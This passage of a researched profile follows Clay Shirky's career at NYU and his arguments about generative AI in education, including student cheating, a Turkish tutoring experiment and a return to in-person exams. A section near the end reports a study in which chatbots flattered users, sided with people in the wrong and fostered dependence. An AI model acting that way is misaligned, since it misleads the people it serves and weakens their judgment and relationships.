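By then Shirky was working in China. He had helped plan NYU Shanghai, a campus whose students are half Chinese and half international. From 2014 to 2017 he was its chief information officer, the executive in charge of computing. Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper, describes that job as helping faculty adapt to teaching in China. He also taught interactive media arts there.

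Part of the difficulty was the internet connection. NYU's *My visit to NYU Shanghai* says that NYU's was the only one of nine Western partnership universities in China with unrestricted internet access. The university could lose this privilege, so keeping unauthorized people off the network was a top priority. In 2009 Shirky had compared China's filters to a line of forts facing the wrong way. Five years later he ran computing at a campus whose exemption from those filters was valuable because they worked on nearly everyone else.

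His short book *Little Rice: Smartphones, Xiaomi, and the Chinese Dream* came out in 2015. Xiaomi, whose name means millet (literally "little rice"), started in 2010 and became one of China's biggest phone makers within a few years by selling good, cheap phones online. He discussed how inventive the company was, and why successful Chinese firms had trouble selling their brands abroad, in the ChinaFile podcast episode *Clay Shirky on Tech and the Internet in China*.

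### One of the meddlesome bureaucrats

Shirky returned to New York in 2017 to work for NYU's provost on educational technology. According to NYU's description of the vice provost's job, he oversees strategy for teaching with technology across the university, working with deans, faculty and the IT department. He also keeps an inventory of NYU's online courses, chairs a faculty committee on the subject, and helps the schools use technology to recruit students, help them learn, and produce "costs savings or new revenues". The description doesn't mention lowering what students pay. In 2013 he had complained that everyone else left that out. When Higher Ed Dive asked him in early 2020 how his views had changed, he said he had become "one of the meddlesome bureaucrats I used to rail against".

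His 2019 essay on humility is the best statement of his approach to the job. He expected technology to become part of nearly all university teaching, but he wrote that no one knows how higher education works. Graduates do better in employment, health, income and lifespan, but when researchers measure one teaching method at a time, they find little or no effect. Shirky took it as settled that college causes these advantages. Some of the difference must come from who goes to college, which he didn't discuss.

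From the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon he took the idea that students learn only from what they themselves do and think. A teacher can influence that but can't do it for them, and neither can a piece of software. Shirky drew five principles from this:

- Use technology only if it usefully changes what the student does or thinks. A company can't build the education in at the factory.
- Add new activities freely, but remove old ones cautiously. Keeping the old ones also gives teachers something to compare the new ones with.
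- Keep a varied diet. Good classes already mix lectures, reading, writing and discussion, and no new tool is good enough to be the only thing students do.
- Preserve human contact, because of the 98 percent of people who can't learn well from materials alone.
- Keep talking about the choices, since nobody gets them right the first time.

Shirky insisted that this meant taking small steps, not moving slowly. A professor could try many small changes in a semester and drop the ones that failed, whereas San Jose State had risked everything at once.

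The advice is sensible, but he didn't address a problem with the second principle, which is that students have limited time and a course that keeps adding things will run out of it. A bigger problem is that if most teaching methods have small effects, a trial in one class can't detect them. A researcher needs about 400 students in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. A professor with 30 students will notice a disaster, and may notice that everyone hates the new software, but will mostly be guessing about whether the students learned more.

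### The semester that moved online

A few months after the essay appeared, the coronavirus forced NYU to do the kind of thing he had warned against in it. The Shanghai campus was closed, so the university moved 293 courses online for about 950 students starting February 17, 2020, according to NYU Shanghai (2020). Shirky led the coordination between his New York staff and their counterparts in Shanghai. The New York team worked until eight or nine at night and then handed over to Shanghai, where it was morning.

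They had first planned to improvise for about two weeks. Then airlines canceled flights, Chinese cities locked down, and it became clear that they were putting together a whole semester, with exams. In an article that Career Education Review reposted, Shirky later said he wished they had made that decision a little earlier. He kept telling deans and faculty that remote instruction, which can keep a student on track through a couple of weeks away, was different from a course designed to be taught online.

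In NYU Shanghai's *So Far, So Good* (2020), the campus's library director said the first week went "much more smoothly than we even hoped for". Her own team had done much of the work, and she was talking about whether students could connect, which is easier to achieve than learning.

Shirky went on to oversee the same change for NYU as a whole. In October 2022 he summed up the experience as "innovation is overrated and execution is underrated". When the crisis hit, his office had stopped looking for the next big innovation and worked on making its existing tools easier to use. In NYU's own polling, the share of undergraduates who wanted the option of online courses had risen from about one in five to two in three.

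### When did he become vice provost for AI?

NYU's *Clay Shirky Keynote* (2017), an account of a talk Shirky gave that October, calls him assistant provost for educational technology. Either NYU promoted him later or the page had his rank wrong. He was vice provost for educational technologies by fall 2019, when the humility essay listed that as his title, and Times Higher Education was still using it in October 2022. Biographies often give the wrong year for his current title, vice provost for AI, and some say he got it in 2017.

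The first dated use of the newer title is from November 30, 2023, when Shirky (2023) wrote *NYU wants your opinion about AI tools* to students as vice provost for AI and technology in education. The National Education Policy Center also gives this title, on an undated page. You On AI Field Guide's *NYU Vice Provost for AI and Technology in Education* claims that NYU created the post that year to deal with generative AI. This is probably wrong too. The American Association of Colleges and Universities lists his duties under the new title in the same words that NYU Shanghai used for the old one. The match isn't proof, since people copy old biographies without updating them, but he also continued to chair the same faculty committee. Most likely NYU renamed his existing job between October 2022 and November 2023 and put AI first in the title.

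## What has he done and argued about AI in education?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Shirky's office soon advised professors to tell students that they learn through effort, and to steer them toward helpful uses of the software. Exactly a year after the release, in a guest essay for Washington Square News (2023), he asked students how they were using ChatGPT. He wrote that they were adapting faster than the faculty or the administration, and that NYU had few ways to hear from them. They could fill in a confidential form or give an interview, and he would share only combined results. He expected AI to transform higher education, but over "20 semesters, not two".

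### What students would not tell their professors

Shirky then gathered opinions from NYU's campuses around the world through a student council he ran with De Angela Duff, an associate vice provost. In October 2025 he told Washington Square News that the main lesson was that students don't trust the university. NYU wants students to tell their professors when they have used AI, but students are only moderately willing. They suspect they will get in trouble for uses a professor dislikes, even if the university has promised they won't. They also know that they learn less when they take shortcuts, but they are short of time and worried about grades. Shirky thought the deeper problem was that students don't confide in professors who act as referees as well as coaches.

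He also explained why NYU had signed a contract with Google for Gemini, its chatbot, and NotebookLM, which answers questions about uploaded documents. Students who could spend $20 a month had better AI than those who couldn't, he said, and he wanted everyone to have the same basic tools. NYU also needed a vendor that would comply with FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of student records. For a long time no company would sign such a contract, and eventually only Google did. According to a teacher's article in Newsday, the Gemini pilot dates to the fall of 2025.

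The contract makes access fairer, but it also gives every student a way to skip the work. Shirky defends the contract by arguing that students were already using AI almost everywhere, so NYU could more easily influence which tools they had than whether they used AI at all.

### Good uses did not drive out bad ones

By then Shirky had given up on his office's original advice. He explained why in *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?* (2025), which the Chronicle of Higher Education published on April 29. He starts from Herbert Simon's point, which he had also used in 2019, that students learn only from what they do and think. Professors assign undergraduates a paper on Hamlet to make them think, not because anyone needs another paper on Hamlet. They grade it assuming that students must understand a subject to write about it, and that the writing shows how much thought they put in. Generative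 AI undermines both assumptions, because a student can now hand in the paper without having done the thinking.

Shirky distinguished engaged uses of AI, such as asking for a practice quiz or for comments on a draft, from lazy ones, such as having it write the paper. His office had treated these as two ends of a spectrum, so it expected that encouraging engaged uses would reduce lazy ones. Late in 2024, professors who had followed the office's advice began telling him, with sadness, that it wasn't working well. He concluded that the two kinds of use are independent, since a student can quiz herself with ChatGPT for one course and have it write her essay for another. Colleges therefore have to discourage lazy uses as well as encourage engaged ones, and Shirky admitted that they didn't know how to do the former, which is the harder problem.

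His evidence came mostly from conversations. One professor's student had asked for an extension because ChatGPT was down on the day an assignment was due. On Reddit, someone who appeared to be an NYU senior wrote that they hated the habit but were too far behind to stop. These stories show that the same person can use AI in both ways, but showing that encouraging engaged uses has no effect would require a comparison with classes where nobody encouraged them.

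### The graduate who could not read

Shirky's most alarming example is William A., a dyslexic student in Clarksville, Tennessee, who finished high school in 2024 with a 3.4 grade average but could not read. For a written assignment, he dictated the topic, pasted the text into a program like ChatGPT, and ran the result through Grammarly to correct its grammar and style. Shirky compared this to the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows instructions for matching characters so well that people outside the room think he understands the language. Shirky feared that students were similarly completing assignments without understanding them.

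The appeals court's opinion in *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (Kethledge, 2025) confirms the main facts, including that William could not spell his own name. Judge Kethledge wrote that the workarounds "simply did the work for him". But the court ruled against the school system because it had for years set goals for reading fluency without teaching him the more basic skill of connecting letters to sounds. Shirky wrote that the school system had defended William's ability to follow instructions as an acceptable substitute for literacy. In the opinion, its defense is that he sat in regular classes, kept an average above 3.0 and moved up each year.

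ChatGPT also came out too late to have caused much of this. The Tennessee Department of State's *Final Order* (2023), the first decision in William's favor, puts him in the second percentile for oral reading fluency in fifth grade. A teacher wrote "This kid can't read" in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release. In the first semester of ninth grade, he averaged 65 on assessments and 96 on homework, classwork and similar grades. He also almost always scored 100 in a special education class, which raised his average further.

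The case supports Shirky's general point that finished assignments can hide a lack of learning. It also suggests a limit to testing students in class, the remedy he proposed a few months later. William's classroom tests had revealed the problem for years, but the school averaged the scores with his other grades and promoted him.

### A chatbot that helped until the exam

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports one of the strongest experiments that Shirky cites. The experiment ran over four 90-minute math sessions with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced and then took an exam on similar problems without books or devices.

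The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only notes and a textbook. Another had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The table gives the estimated average scores out of 100.

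| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The exam loss was 5.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, too little for a single professor to notice. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

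The researchers concluded that students had mostly used GPT Base as a crutch. It gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for one, so it might also have taught students wrong methods. If that were the main cause, the drop in exam scores should have been larger on the kinds of problem where it made more errors of logic, and it wasn't clearly so. The 51 percent figure is for a 2023 model, and students would be more tempted to copy from a more accurate one. A 2026 meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

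In his April essay, Shirky quoted the result for GPT Base but left out GPT Tutor, which almost eliminated the harm. The researchers later changed their title to *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. That August, Shirky answered that students with a tutor that only guides them can still open another program that gives answers. The experiment can't settle this, because a teacher and a staff member were in the room to stop students from using other programs, which nobody does at home.

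Other studies also suggest that the form of the help matters. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people, in which those who got math help written by ChatGPT gained 17 percent and those with no help gained less than 2 percent. The 2026 study *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI mentoring could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its designers barred it from supplying answers. Good evidence supports Shirky's claim that an ordinary chatbot can improve students' work while they learn less. The Turkish experiment doesn't show how much less they would learn over a whole degree, since it covered one subject at one school and tested students right after they practiced.

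### Back to the blue book

Shirky opened his New York Times essay of August 26, 2025, *Students Hate Them. Universities Need Them*, with a philosophy professor at NYU's Abu Dhabi campus who had tried talking with students about how AI could interfere with their learning, but it hadn't worked. An extract in University of Toronto Schools' *LEVR's thoughts NY Times article* lists other failures. Students assigned to criticize an AI's answer could have AI write the criticism. Detection software accused innocent students and missed text that guilty students had lightly edited.

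He now wanted colleges to replace take-home papers with work that students do in front of someone: essays handwritten in blue exam booklets, oral exams and required office hours. He called these the medieval options, according to *Colleges should go ‘medieval’ on students to beat AI cheating* (Ma, 2025). In medieval universities, where books were scarce, students mostly listened and talked, and written assignments became important only centuries later.

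Shirky conceded that this is hard to do in classes of several hundred, though he suggested that teaching assistants could do some of the work. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 200 students takes 50 hours. In a comment on *I, chatbot*, an essay by Shirky that Yale's alumni magazine published around the start of 2026, a professor with 40 years' experience said he now assigned papers only if students could defend them aloud, but that "the numbers defeat this mode of teaching very quickly". The historian Nils Gilman expects live assessment to create demand for more professors, according to a summary of his argument by Yisu (2026) in *AI × LEARNING*. But in 2014 Shirky had argued that most colleges could no longer afford the full-time faculty they already had.

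He also conceded that timed tests may favor students who think quickly over those who think deeply. Disabled students have a stronger complaint. William A. needed extra time and used software that read text aloud, so a timed, handwritten essay would mostly have measured his dyslexia. Colleges can make exceptions, but each one adds to the staff's work. Live exams also make the professor more of a referee, the role Shirky blamed for students' silence. He used to end his own courses in a way that avoids some of these problems, with final papers due in week 12 and students then answering questions about what they had written.

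Another objection is that graduates will need to work with AI. Gans, in *Blue books are a bad idea*, praised *Here Comes Everybody* but called universities' proposed solution to the problem misguided. *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of short essays written for a Chronicle forum that November. In it, Avinash Collis argued that students who don't use AI are at an unfair disadvantage, so teachers should find out how best to use it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, wanted colleges to separate essential skills from incidental ones. For example, children still have to learn arithmetic, but calculus students can use calculators.

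Shirky would agree about the children, since he had made a similar point about calculators in April. The disagreement is over which courses need students to write without help. A history professor may think that working out an argument on paper is most of the subject, while an engineering professor may care only that the report is clear. Persuasion's *Colleges Are Surrendering to AI* recommends both plenty of traditional essays written without digital tools and practice at pushing AI further. Shirky's proposal allows both, because a professor can let students prepare with Gemini and then examine them without it. It would neglect AI skills only if live exams replaced all other work.

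### Letting software handle other people

In 2023 a friend of Shirky's learned that students in her class were typing her questions into ChatGPT and reading its replies aloud. At the time Shirky saw this as cognitive offloading, using AI to reduce the thinking a task requires. He later decided it was an early case of what he calls emotional offloading, using AI to reduce the effort of dealing with people. He wrote in *Students Are Skipping the Hardest Part of Growing Up* (New York Times, February 1, 2026) that emotional offloading worried him more.

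His reasoning comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed that nobody gets full instructions for a new social role. People learn by trying, and often by embarrassing themselves. At a panel, Shirky heard teenagers describe using AI to go over past conversations and rehearse difficult ones. He thought that people who constantly check their instincts this way may never develop good ones. But a girl who rehearses telling a friend something hard may then do so, and may do it better. Shirky's examples don't show whether the teenagers were preparing for conversations or avoiding them. His figure for young adults who felt anxious on most days, 41 percent, dates from 2022. It may help explain why they turned to chatbots, but it can't show how chatbots affected them.

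His main scientific evidence is about flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models between March and August 2025. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers then had 800 adults each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behavior as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

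On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgment were larger in a separate experiment with written scenarios.

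The version that Science published on March 26, 2026, after Shirky's essay, strengthens the result. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 people. The advice swayed participants' judgment about as much when they were told that it came from a human as when they were not. Flattery from a person can do the same damage, but the models flattered more than people did and are always available.

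The study supports Shirky's claim only indirectly. The comparison chatbot was critical, not neutral, so criticism may have widened the gap by making people more apologetic. The participants were American adults with an average age of about 38, not students learning to be adults. Shirky compared such conversations to cigarettes, "both corrosive and addictive", but the researchers measured what people said they would do after one session, which was too short for anyone to become addicted or lose a social skill. In *I, chatbot* he seems to have counted this paper as two studies, since both of the findings he cites on flattery appear in it.

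Shirky wanted a collective response, because he thought individuals who gave up AI would only form a counterculture. He compared AI to smartphones. Schools and governments treated smartphone overuse as a matter of willpower for almost two decades before they tried classroom bans and age limits on social media. At that pace, he wrote, they would not address AI's effect on relationships until the late 2030s. His suggestions included more live conversation in offices and on dating sites. On New Zealand radio, in RNZ's *Using AI to avoid hard conversations* (2026), he repeated the warning about avoiding difficult conversations.

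### Is AI changing universities quickly or slowly?

In the October 2025 interview, Shirky said that he disliked the story that change now comes faster than ever. He called "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the most important paper on AI. They argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as other powerful technologies have, because organizations are slow to change how they work. Shirky told people to stop treating AI as an unprecedented meteor strike. A few months later, he wrote in *I, chatbot* that in decades of studying the subject he had never seen anything adopted so quickly. In February he called AI "a meteor strike" on universities' rules about academic integrity.

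The same Yale essay offers a way to reconcile most of this. Shirky wrote that students had adopted AI at a dizzying speed, but universities had been relatively slow to work it into what they do. A student needs only an account, while a department has to rewrite assignments and courses, and the tools may change before it finishes. The long view therefore suits curriculum planning better than homework, where the damage Shirky describes was already happening.

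His descriptions of the tools also have to be read with their dates in mind. In April 2025 he called AI strikingly powerful and surprisingly inept by turns. Around the start of 2026 he wrote that it could produce a competent essay faster than a person could type one, but that a high score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, showed only that a model could do well on the LSAT. His point about the LSAT is still good advice for interpreting test scores, but it now understates what the software can do. By July 2026, according to Yisu, OpenAI counted about 1.3 million people a week using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics.

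Shirky has written about harm to learning and relationships, and about companies that profit from flattering their users. He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or on its use in weapons or cyberattacks. He praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for what it says about the pace of change. The essay also discusses catastrophic risks and argues against basing policy on the prospect of superintelligence, but his praise doesn't show that he agrees with those parts.

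In July 2026 Shirky commented on the firing of Jay Rothman, president of the University of Wisconsin system. The regents had dismissed Rothman in April, partly over AI, after complaining that he had no real strategy for it. Rothman thought a system-wide policy wouldn't help because each university was handling the matter itself. In the Chronicle's report, as Yisu quotes it, Shirky recommended "a broad, complicated conversation that has no easy answers". NYU's own approach is fairly close to Rothman's, since Shirky wrote in *I, chatbot* that NYU, like Yale and most other universities, leaves decisions about acceptable uses of AI to departments and individual professors.
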